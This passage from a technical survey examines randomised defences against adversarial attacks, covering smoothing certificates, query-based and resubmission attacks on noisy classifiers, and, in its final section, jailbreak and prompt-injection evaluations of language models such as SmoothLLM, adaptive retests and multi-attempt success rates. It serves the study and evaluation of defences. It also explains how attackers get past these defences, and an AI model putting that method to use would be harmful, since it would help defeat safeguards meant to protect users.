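One defence used up to six of BaRT's random transformations. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without an attack to over 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The other defence added Gaussian noise. With σ at 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at one particular wrong label almost always failed before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards.

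These success rates exclude pictures that already met the attacker's goal. For an attack aiming at any wrong label, those are the pictures the model already got wrong. The exclusion doesn't affect BaRT's final result, because a success rate near 100% leaves almost no correct pictures either way. It does make the final result harder to compare with the earlier stages, when the noise was still causing many errors. A network that has never seen the noise may also have gradients that vary more between draws, so some of its early resistance could be due to the attack failing to find changes that would have worked.

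### How a vote can come with a proof

Randomised smoothing uses noise differently. It starts with an ordinary classifier *f*, called the base classifier, and returns the label that *f* gives most often to noisy copies of the picture:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big[f(x + \eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the most common label has a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is more than one half, the vote cannot change for any alteration shorter than

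$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where length is the straight-line distance and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The proof is based on the worst possible base classifier. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and *f* gives the wrong label to 10% of it. When the attacker moves the picture, the cloud moves with it. The attacker gains most if the entire wrong region lies beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. For 10% of the cloud to be beyond the boundary, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, which is 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Once the picture has moved that far, half of the cloud is beyond the boundary and the vote is tied.

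This arrangement is the worst possible for the defender, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network. The formula is also the best possible for two labels, because if *p* is all that one knows about *f*, one can never rule out that a longer change would succeed.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
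2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit for *p* that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

The second step needs new copies because the first batch was used to choose the label, so its count would be biased upwards. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the lower limit for *p* is 99.993% and the radius is 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the radius is at most 3.2σ.

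Predicting a label without a certificate takes fewer noisy copies. The defence classifies perhaps 100 and abstains unless one label is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit this. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a change of length 0.6 could lower the correct label's probability to 53%. With two labels and 100 copies, the winner needs at least 67 votes, so the defence would abstain more than 99% of the time, which is a failure if the system needs an answer. The certificate would still hold, because it guarantees only that the correct label stays more probable than any other, even if 100 copies are too few to show it.

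### How a Euclidean radius compares with 8/255

Most scores in the earlier sections used a limit on each pixel value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the total length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} = 1.74.$$

A certificate with a radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees safety against changes of just under three levels per value. Covering changes of eight levels takes a radius of 1.74, and to reach that with σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to label 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly. With σ = 1 it would need only 95.9%, but that much noise also hides more of the picture.

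On ImageNet the gap is wider because each picture has more pixels. A change of 4/255 to every value of a picture 224 pixels wide and high has a length of 6.1, and 8/255 gives 12.2. Papers usually report certified radii on ImageNet up to 2 or 3.

### What the guarantee says about one noisy prediction

The radius applies to the vote. Many noisy defences, including diffusion purifiers as researchers usually test them, make one random prediction instead. The same worst-case argument gives a weaker guarantee for that prediction. After a change of length *d*, the probability that it is correct is at least

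$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

The table uses the same example, in which σ is 0.5 and one noisy prediction is right 90% of the time without an attack.

| Length of the change | One noisy prediction is right at least | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | correct |
| 0.4 | 68% | correct |
| 0.6 | 53% | correct |
| 0.8 | 38% | no guarantee |

The radius of 0.64 overstates the robustness of a defence that predicts only once, since near that distance the defence may be wrong almost half the time.

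The formula is still useful because it gives a lower limit on accuracy when the noise is hidden, and attacks cannot give one. The limit does not hold when the noise is fixed, because the base classifier may have an adversarial example for every draw of the noise.

### Pinot and colleagues' bounds

Pinot and colleagues reached a similar guarantee in 2019 without a vote. Their theorem limits how much accuracy any attack can take from a network with noise inside it:

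$$\text{loss of accuracy} \le 1 - e^{-\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big].$$

Here κ limits how far the attack can shift the distribution of the network's output. *H*(*x*) is the entropy of that output without an attack, which is zero if the network always gives the same label and grows as the labels become more varied. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The noise comes from a suitable family of distributions, which includes the Gaussian.
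- The defence uses hidden noise.
- The score is the average accuracy of one prediction.
- If the noise enters at a later layer, the designer can limit how far a change to the picture moves that layer's input.

The last condition is hard to meet in a deep network, because each layer can amplify the change. In their main experiments, Pinot and colleagues avoided the problem by adding noise to the picture itself. The layers after the noise don't have to meet any conditions, since no later processing can make two noisy pictures easier to tell apart.

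For Gaussian noise on the picture, κ can be as small as *d*²/(2σ²). If a network is right 90% of the time, gives one other label the rest of the time, and faces a change of length *d* = σ, the theorem bounds the loss at 56 points. The bound is still 28 points with no attack (*d* = 0), so it is far from tight.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give a better bound for Gaussian noise:

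$$\text{loss of accuracy} \le 2\,\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

The loss is zero when *d* = 0 and at most 38 points when *d* = σ. This 38-point limit is the largest loss that Cohen and colleagues' formula allows for any value of *p*. If an evaluator knows that *p* is 90%, the formula lowers the limit to 29 points. The 2021 bound is weaker, but it needs only the classifier's overall accuracy, not a separate estimate for each picture.

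On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report over 82% accuracy without an attack and a guaranteed 45% against changes of length 0.5. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a length of 0.5 corresponds to only 0.25 on the usual scale.

The 2019 experiments also included attacks on each pixel value, with EOT over 80 draws. A network with Gaussian noise kept 58.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. But the PGD attack was probably weak, because an undefended network kept 38.4% under the same type of attack, and a strong one would normally leave it close to zero. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that many more draws would lower their scores, but add that accuracy could never fall below their theoretical bound. However, the change at that attack budget is 6.7 times as long as the noise's standard deviation. For a change that long, even the tighter 2021 formula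 allows a loss of 99.9 points, so neither formula guarantees any of the 58.7%.

The bounds also apply to DiffPure, because it starts by adding Gaussian noise and everything after that is further processing. On CIFAR-10, that noise is much larger than the attacker's change to any one pixel value, but the attacker changes all the values together, and the length of the whole change is about ten times the noise's standard deviation. The guarantee is again worthless, so it can't show how many of the 29 unresolved points in DiffPure's score come from hiding the noise.

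Researchers sometimes overstate what these proofs show. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), for example, write in *Purify++* that Cohen and colleagues proved that adding Gaussian noise makes any classifier more robust. The proof covers only the vote, and it gives no radius when *p* is one half or less. Even the vote does not make a linear classifier more robust. Zhang and colleagues also tested a diffusion purifier on handwritten digits. Its accuracy under attack rose from 90.5% with no noise in the reverse stage to 93.4% with noise at three-quarters of full strength, but no proof supports that gain.

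### Certified accuracy now

Cohen and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers with the accuracy of an undefended network under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If the certified accuracy is higher, the smoothed classifier must therefore be more robust, even if the attack was weak, with a small allowance for sampling error. They found that the smoothed classifiers did substantially better. The noise at test time doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the base classifier had also trained on noisy pictures and the undefended network had not.

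Since 2023, much of the work has used diffusion-denoised smoothing. The defence adds Gaussian noise to copies of the picture, removes the noise from each copy with a single step of a diffusion model, classifies the results and takes a vote. Unlike DiffPure, it provides a certificate. The base classifier can be an existing network, because the diffusion model gives it fairly clean pictures.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured 64.4%, 52.4% and 24.0% at the same radii for diffusion-denoised smoothing, choosing the better of two noise levels at each radius. Diffusion-denoised smoothing also used a much larger classifier, so the denoiser may account for only part of the improvement.

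Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. Sun and colleagues noticed that the best noise level varies from picture to picture, so they trained a second network to choose it. Because an attacker might try to change that choice, they also smoothed the second network and certified that its choice stays the same within a radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. These are their results for CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

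| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Chosen for each picture | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.2σ for 10,000 copies. They do not mean that an attack would succeed on every picture.

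Choosing the noise level for each picture gives one system that does fairly well at every radius, though a fixed level does better at most of them. At a radius of 0.5, the method scores 45.3%, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method of its kind, a relative gain of 15.6%. Certifying one picture took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for a fixed noise level.

Other recent results also depend on the radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, the best method at radii below 0.5 is still one from 2019 that uses no denoiser and trains the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed one. As the radius grows, methods without a denoiser lose accuracy faster than methods with one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that on 250 ImageNet pictures, combining five denoised versions of each noisy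 copy, instead of using one, lowered ordinary accuracy but raised certified accuracy. Voting helps on easy pictures because it makes an already likely correct label even more likely.

Few of these figures can be compared with the attack scores for diffusion purifiers, because the perturbation budgets differ. One shared budget is a straight-line distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. At that distance, diffusion-denoised smoothing with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 57.0%, and DiffPure scored 79.45% under Lee and Kim's attack. The 22-point difference does not show that DiffPure is more robust, because 79.45% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy and 57.0% is a lower bound on that of diffusion-denoised smoothing. The two systems also use different classifiers.

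The 8.8% certified at radius 1.75 is a valid lower bound on that smoothed classifier's accuracy when an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, because the radius covers every such change. The true accuracy is probably much higher, since the radius also covers changes that exceed this limit, such as turning three pixel values from black to white.

### When ignoring the noise helps

Cohen and colleagues' formula appears to contradict the trade-off between robustness and invariance. The less often noise changes the base classifier's prediction, the closer *p* is to 1 and the larger the certified radius.

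Gao and colleagues reason that if noise never changes the label a classifier gives any picture, the noise can't protect the classifier. That is correct, but no useful classifier can meet this condition when the noise is Gaussian. Gaussian noise can turn any picture into any other with some tiny probability, so the classifier would have to give all pictures the same label.

A network can, however, learn to classify nearly all noisy copies of an ordinary picture correctly. If it labels 99% of them correctly, the regions that cause errors make up at most 1% of the cloud. Some may be close to the picture, where an attacker could find them in the base classifier, but they are too small to change the result of the vote. The vote is then robust because the network tolerates noise. Gao and colleagues exempt randomised smoothing from their criticism when it is used to certify a decision.

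Their successful attacks on fine-tuned, noisy models are also consistent with the certificates. Those attacks had a budget of 8/255, which allows changes of length 12.2 on a standard ImageNet picture, several times any radius that smoothing certifies.

A defence can also choose at random between different models. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence as a game and concludes that some random classifier can outperform any deterministic one. This can't be true of every task under a simple budget, because no random classifier can beat 69.1% in the one-dimensional example. The result must depend on how the paper defines the game. The paper's random classifier scored 55% on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, but a stronger attack could lower both scores.

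In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues recommend a similar use of randomness. They suggest dividing a task into parts that rely on different evidence, such as separate frequency bands in a recording of speech, and choosing between them at random. Each part would have to recognise the input well by itself, and a change that fools one part should not fool the others. The defence would then resemble choosing between two classifiers with a coin toss, and its value would depend on how many parts a single change within the budget could fool.

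## Does it matter how often the attacker can query or try again?

Most people who attack a deployed classifier see only its answers to the pictures they submit. Noise hinders an attacker who uses those answers to search for an adversarial example, because it makes the scores that guide the search less reliable. But if the defence draws new noise for each query, the noise helps an attacker who keeps submitting the same picture until the classifier makes an error.

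### What one comparison costs

Score-based attacks use the classifier's confidence scores. Many of them repeatedly change the picture slightly, submit it, and keep the change if the correct label's score falls.

Suppose a change lowers the average score by Δ, and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of *s*. The attacker submits both versions of the picture *n* times and averages the scores. Each average has a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the standard error of the difference is *s*√(2/*n*). For Δ to be twice that,

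$$n = 8\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

If Δ is a tenth of *s*, the attacker needs 800 queries for each version, or 1,600 per comparison, to choose correctly about 98% of the time. With one query for each version, that falls to 53%. A limit of 10,000 queries allows only six of the 1,600-query comparisons. By contrast, Square Attack, which changes random squares of the picture, needed an average of 137 queries to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network in the tests reported in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021).

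The attacker doesn't have to be this certain at every step, for the same reason that PGD can work with noisy gradients. Larger changes also take fewer queries. If Δ grows in proportion to the size of the change, a change ten times as large needs a hundredth as many.

### Two defences that add noise

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that adding even a little noise to the input neutralises most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues considered this an overestimate, because an attacker can respond by taking larger steps. Their own defence also adds Gaussian noise to every submitted picture, and in their analysis the protection depends on the ratio of that noise to the attacker's step. They tested NES, an attack that estimates gradients by querying random nearby pictures. When the noise and the step were both 0.01 on CIFAR-10, it almost never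 failed. But steps that are too large can weaken the attack. On ImageNet, raising them from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Qin and colleagues tested attackers who average repeated readings. The table shows how often two attacks failed when they had 10,000 queries in total and averaged one, five or ten readings at each point.

| Attack | 1 reading | 5 readings | 10 readings |
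|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| NES, ImageNet | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Averaging more than halved the failure rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 without any extra queries. It hardly helped NES, but NES was using steps of 0.001 against noise of 0.02. When steps are that small relative to the noise, making them larger should help far more than averaging ten readings. When the experimenters tuned the step size and the number of readings for each attack, NES failed on only 5% of pictures for a noisy CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1% for the same network without noise.

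In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to a network's hidden layers instead. They count a picture as adversarial if the noisy network's average output classifies it wrongly, and they assume that small noise leaves this average equal to the original network's output. They point out that every adversarial example for the original network is then also one for the noisy network. Under this definition and assumption, the defence can only make adversarial examples harder to find.

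In their tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with this defence kept 54.5% accuracy under a Square Attack limited to 1,000 queries, with one reading per point. Averaging ten readings per point lowered accuracy to 37.3% with the same limit, and to 21.1% with a limit of 10,000. Without averaging, the extra queries would have lowered accuracy only slightly. In another test of nearly the same model, accuracy was still 52.8% after 10,000 queries with one reading per point.

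Neither group tested transfer attacks. Nguyen and colleagues leave them to future work, although their assumption implies that a transferred picture that fools the original network will fool the noisy one on average. Qin and colleagues argue that an attacker could rarely obtain the training data needed to build a good substitute model. Fenaux and colleagues reply that training data often comes from public sources, and that a transfer attack needs only one submission, so limiting queries doesn't stop it. They also found that, against defended CIFAR-10 models, even the least effective defended substitute lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more, on average, than undefended substitutes did. Their study groups all defended models together, so it doesn't show how well transfer attacks work against noise.

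### Changing the scores but not the label

Some defences change only the confidence scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all of a network's logits by the same random positive number. This changes the scores but not their order, so every picture keeps its label and *R* stays the same. The defence can reduce the success of score-based attacks only by lowering *q*. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does nothing against attacks that read only labels.

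Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that attackers can average noise away, so their defence uses a deterministic distortion instead. For each picture, it calculates altered scores whose gradient points away from the direction the attacker needs, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change to the scores. Averaging can't remove this distortion because it is the same each time the attacker queries that picture.

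With a limit of 1,000 queries, gradient confusion lowered the success rate of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.4% to 30.7%. Random logit scaling lowered it to 47.3% and noise on the input to 80.5%. The successful attacks on gradient confusion took only 11 queries on average, so the rest of the 1,000 queries added few successes, as we'd expect if the search kept getting stuck.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet model. The first averages ten readings per point and had a success rate of 24.0%. The second, Pendulum, reverses direction whenever the search stops making progress. Dashtbani and colleagues had designed it for an earlier defence that bends the scores into a wave. Its success rate was 30.1%, which Javeri and colleagues treat as the worst case.

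However, plain Square Attack had succeeded on 33.8% of pictures for the same type of model, so both adaptive attacks apparently made the search worse. Averaging was bound to make it worse, because ten identical answers use up ten queries and contain no more information than one. The test therefore can't show how the defence would do against an attack designed for it. A transfer test would also be uninformative, because the defence never changes a label, so transferred pictures succeed exactly as often as they do on the undefended model.

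An attacker who reads only labels can get around both of these defences, but usually needs more queries. Dashtbani and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of queries, compared with dozens for a good score-based attack. However, Nguyen and colleagues found one label-only attack more effective than the score-based ones they tried.

Noise that changes labels can make label-only attacks fail too. HopSkipJump, for example, starts from a misclassified picture and repeatedly halves the distance to the original to find where the label changes. One wrong label can send this search to the wrong half. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, randomly changed 5% of the labels from a handwritten-digit classifier. The median change that HopSkipJump needed to fool it rose from 0.006 to 0.022, which made the classifier look almost four times as robust.

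Their own attack estimates how noisy the answers are near the boundary and adjusts its number of queries accordingly. It still found changes of 0.006, using about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump. The random labels had therefore slowed the attack somewhat without making the classifier more robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that several published random defences gave almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks.

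### Submitting the same picture again

The second attacker submits the same picture repeatedly, without searching for a better one. If the noise is new and independent for each submission, and the classifier labels the picture correctly with probability *p* each time, it labels all *N* submissions correctly with probability *p*ᴺ. When *p* is 98%, the probability of 50 correct labels in a row is 36%, and the first error takes an average of 50 tries. The attacker needs no scores, gradients or substitute model, and doesn't even have to alter the picture.

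Lucas and colleagues call this effect the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. To measure it for randomised smoothing, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, divided the results into groups of *n*, and took a vote in each group. They used the share of correct votes as *p* for that picture and calculated *p*ᴺ. They compared this with a deterministic version that used the same noise for every prediction.

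The deterministic version's accuracy stayed the same however many times the attacker tried, while the random version's accuracy kept falling. Using more copies per vote slowed the fall, but the random version was still less robust with the original 100 copies.

To see why voting helps, suppose there are two possible labels and the network labels 70% of the noisy copies of a picture correctly.

| Copies per vote | One vote is correct | 50 votes in a row are correct |
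|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | almost never |
| 5 | 84% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 98% | 41% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Voting works less well when the labels are nearly tied. If the network gets only 52% of the copies right, a vote over 101 copies is correct about 66% of the time, and at least one of 50 tries will almost certainly give a wrong label. Pictures like this could explain why the effect remained at 100 copies.

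Lucas and colleagues state that the random version can never beat the deterministic one against this attacker. This is true on average over the possible fixed draws, because the deterministic version then survives with probability *p*, which is at least the random version's *p*ᴺ. But it is not true for every picture. A picture with *p* = 98% has a 2% chance of getting a fixed draw that misclassifies it, and then the attacker succeeds on every try.

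A defender could calculate the noise from the picture itself, so that resubmitting an identical picture always gives the same answer. The attacker could still get a new draw by changing one pixel value by one level. Using the same noise for all pictures prevents this, but it also gives stable answers to an attacker who compares them while searching for a picture that fools the model.

Voting has a similar trade-off. It protects against resubmission by removing most of the randomness from the answer, but Qin and colleagues point out that this also helps a query attacker estimate gradients more accurately. The defender must also run the network once for every copy.

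### When a failed try has a price

The total number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty if some queries can get the attacker penalised. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note that a filter for forbidden content may suspend an account after flagging a picture, but not after accepting one. They found that existing label-only attacks produce many flagged queries, and designed versions that produce 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, though some of these need many more queries in total.

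*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even the few hundred flagged queries these attacks still make are enough to alert a defender, who can then limit the attacker's rate, block the account or ask a person to investigate. Unflagged queries also use resources. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), stealthy attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones.

Noise can make a search much easier to detect. If an attack would produce 300 flagged queries without noise, taking ten readings at every point could raise that to 3,000. But noise can also make resubmitting the same picture less conspicuous than a search. If the filter flags a forbidden picture 98% of the time, an average of 49 attempts will be flagged before one gets through. If the filter suspends an account after ten flagged attempts, each account has an 18% chance of success, so the attacker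 needs five or six accounts on average.

### Which deployments gain from noise?

Whether noise helps depends partly on whether each query is also a real attempt. Suppose an attacker uses a spam filter's live decisions to guide a search, and needs only one message to get through. If the filter blocks each message with 99.9% probability and the noise is independent, it has about a 0.005% chance of blocking all 10,000 messages, even if the attacker learns nothing from the decisions. Defences that randomise the scores but never the label avoid this problem.

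A strict limit on queries may make the noise unnecessary. A login system that allows only five attempts stops almost any query-based search without it. Fresh noise can also help an impostor who retries. If it causes a 2% error rate on the impostor's picture, five attempts give about a 10% chance of getting in, whereas a deterministic system that rejects the picture once will reject it every time. Noise could still help against an attack picture transferred from another model if the picture works on only some draws of the noise, but the defender has to weigh this benefit against the extra chance that noise gives to repeated attempts.

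At the other extreme, an attacker with unlimited queries can average away noise in the scores. If the noise affects the label and one error is enough, the attacker can also keep resubmitting the picture until the model gets it wrong. Noise is most useful between these extremes, when the attacker can make enough queries to break the undefended model but not enough to average out the noise. Noise also helps when the attacker searches on a service that returns scores but has to submit the final picture elsewhere, with only one try.

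In such a setting, forcing the attacker to make more queries can be worthwhile even if every adversarial example remains. In the tuned tests by Qin and colleagues, input noise raised the average number of queries for a successful Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network from 137 to 762, and the attack's failure rate from 2% to 11.6%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. A defender can reasonably claim that, with the noise, successful attacks of this kind took more than five times as many queries on average, as long as they name the attack and the query limit and don't present the increase as higher robust accuracy.

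## Do the same errors affect attack success rates for language models?

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them while doing a task for someone else. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate. A low rate is as ambiguous as high accuracy under attack, since prompts that work may be rare or the attack may have failed to find them. Text also brings its own problems because it is discrete, models sample their answers at random, and someone has to judge whether an answer counts as a success.

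### Searching without small steps

An attacker can raise a pixel value by one level, but can't make an equally small change to a word. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and convert each one into a list of numbers. The gradient shows how the loss would change if those numbers moved a little, but the new numbers usually don't match any token. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to choose possible replacements, and has to test them by running the model. GCG, a well-known attack of this kind, uses about 256,000 queries to produce one string of 20 tokens.

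Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend searching directly over possible texts. An attack on a language model can therefore have a low *q* even if the defence doesn't affect the gradients.

### SmoothLLM

The closest parallel to randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a picture, is a defence from 2023. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that the strings GCG adds to a request often stop working when a few characters change. Their defence works as follows:

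1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Get the model's response to every copy.
3. Have a judge, usually a program, label each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the responses that agree with it.

The guarantee is a formula for the probability that the vote blocks an attack. It assumes that the added string is "*k*-unstable", which means that the attack works if fewer than *k* characters of the string change and fails if *k* or more do. If α is the probability that one altered copy blocks the attack, then

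$$P(\text{blocked}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For example, suppose a prompt has 168 characters, of which the attacker added 95, and the attack fails once 8 of those 95 have changed. If the defence replaces 16 characters at random in each copy of the prompt, at least 8 of the attacker's characters change in about 78% of copies. A vote over ten copies then blocks the attack about 99% of the time.

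The certificate for pictures covers every change within a radius and requires no assumptions about the network, whereas SmoothLLM's formula covers only attacks that are fragile in this way. An attacker who knows the defence has good reason to look for an attack that isn't. Robey and colleagues tested one such attack, PAIR, which writes its prompts in ordinary language, and its success rate fell by only half on two of the models they tested.

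*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls the gap between the assumption and real attacks a fundamental limitation. It replaces the assumption with a probabilistic one based on measured attack results, so the new guarantee depends on which attacks the researchers measured. They tested only models with 7 billion parameters and acknowledge that the pattern may not hold for other models.

The original results were impressive for their time. With eight or more copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on two open models from 2023, down from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. The defence also made the models less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

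Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they optimised against a differentiable substitute and tested the resulting prompts on the real defence. These prompts did no better than ones made for the undefended model. That may only mean the substitute was a poor guide, as the imitation networks were in the original evaluation of BaRT.

### Retests with stronger attackers

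Nasr and colleagues retested 12 other language-model defences, using a competition with over 500 human participants and automated searches adapted to each defence. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority. Many of the original evaluations used fixed lists of old attack prompts, or general-purpose attacks with little computing power.

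One of the 12 defences relies on a prompt that the attacker doesn't know, so it is a little like a classifier with hidden noise. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy lowered this attack's success rate by about 19 percentage points.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. In the other 31%, the automated search therefore missed attacks that existed. Automated attacks can also outperform people. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI trained to attack other models succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share of the same set.

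OpenAI also reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training since GPT-5.3, so this result shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a new attacker.

Comparing two attacks can also expose a search failure in tests of language models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study in which Cisco attacked 15 models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. The success rate on Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about 18% with single prompts and 73% with conversations. But on all three of Amazon's Nova models, conversations succeeded less often than single prompts. An attacker who may take several turns can always stop after the first, so the conversations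 should have done at least as well. Unless the two tests used different requests or scoring rules, the conversation attacks missed prompts that work on those models.

### One attempt or a hundred

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *K* attempts with probability

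$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

This is the attacker's side of the formula *p*ᴺ for a noisy classifier that has to be right every time. An average success rate doesn't determine the result of repeated attempts, because *p* can vary between prompts. Both models in this invented example have an average success rate of 1%.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |
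| Every prompt succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |

Real models fall between the two rows. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If all the targets had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. Some targets must have been much harder to attack than the average, which can't be inferred from the 4.7% alone.

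Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are, can change the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds without changing the average success rate for a single attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from two Llama 2 models to 100 harmful prompts. The success rate for a single response stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

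They also criticise an earlier comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack could succeed on any of 392 responses per prompt, while the second had only one response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

### Success rates in system cards

Some developers now break down attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic did so in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, using a prompt injection benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. The last column shows what the 15-attempt rate would be if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent.

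| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Allowing 15 attempts raised the attack success rate at least sixfold for all three models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% is about sixty times its failure rate against GPT-Red, although that test used direct injections and this one used injections hidden in material the model reads.

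The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that human participants wrote against other models and that transferred well between them. It therefore tests whether those attacks also work on Opus 5, and an attacker who had targeted Opus 5 directly might have succeeded more often. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include them.

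The same card has results for Opus 5, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, against attackers who got many attempts at each scenario.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected, if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
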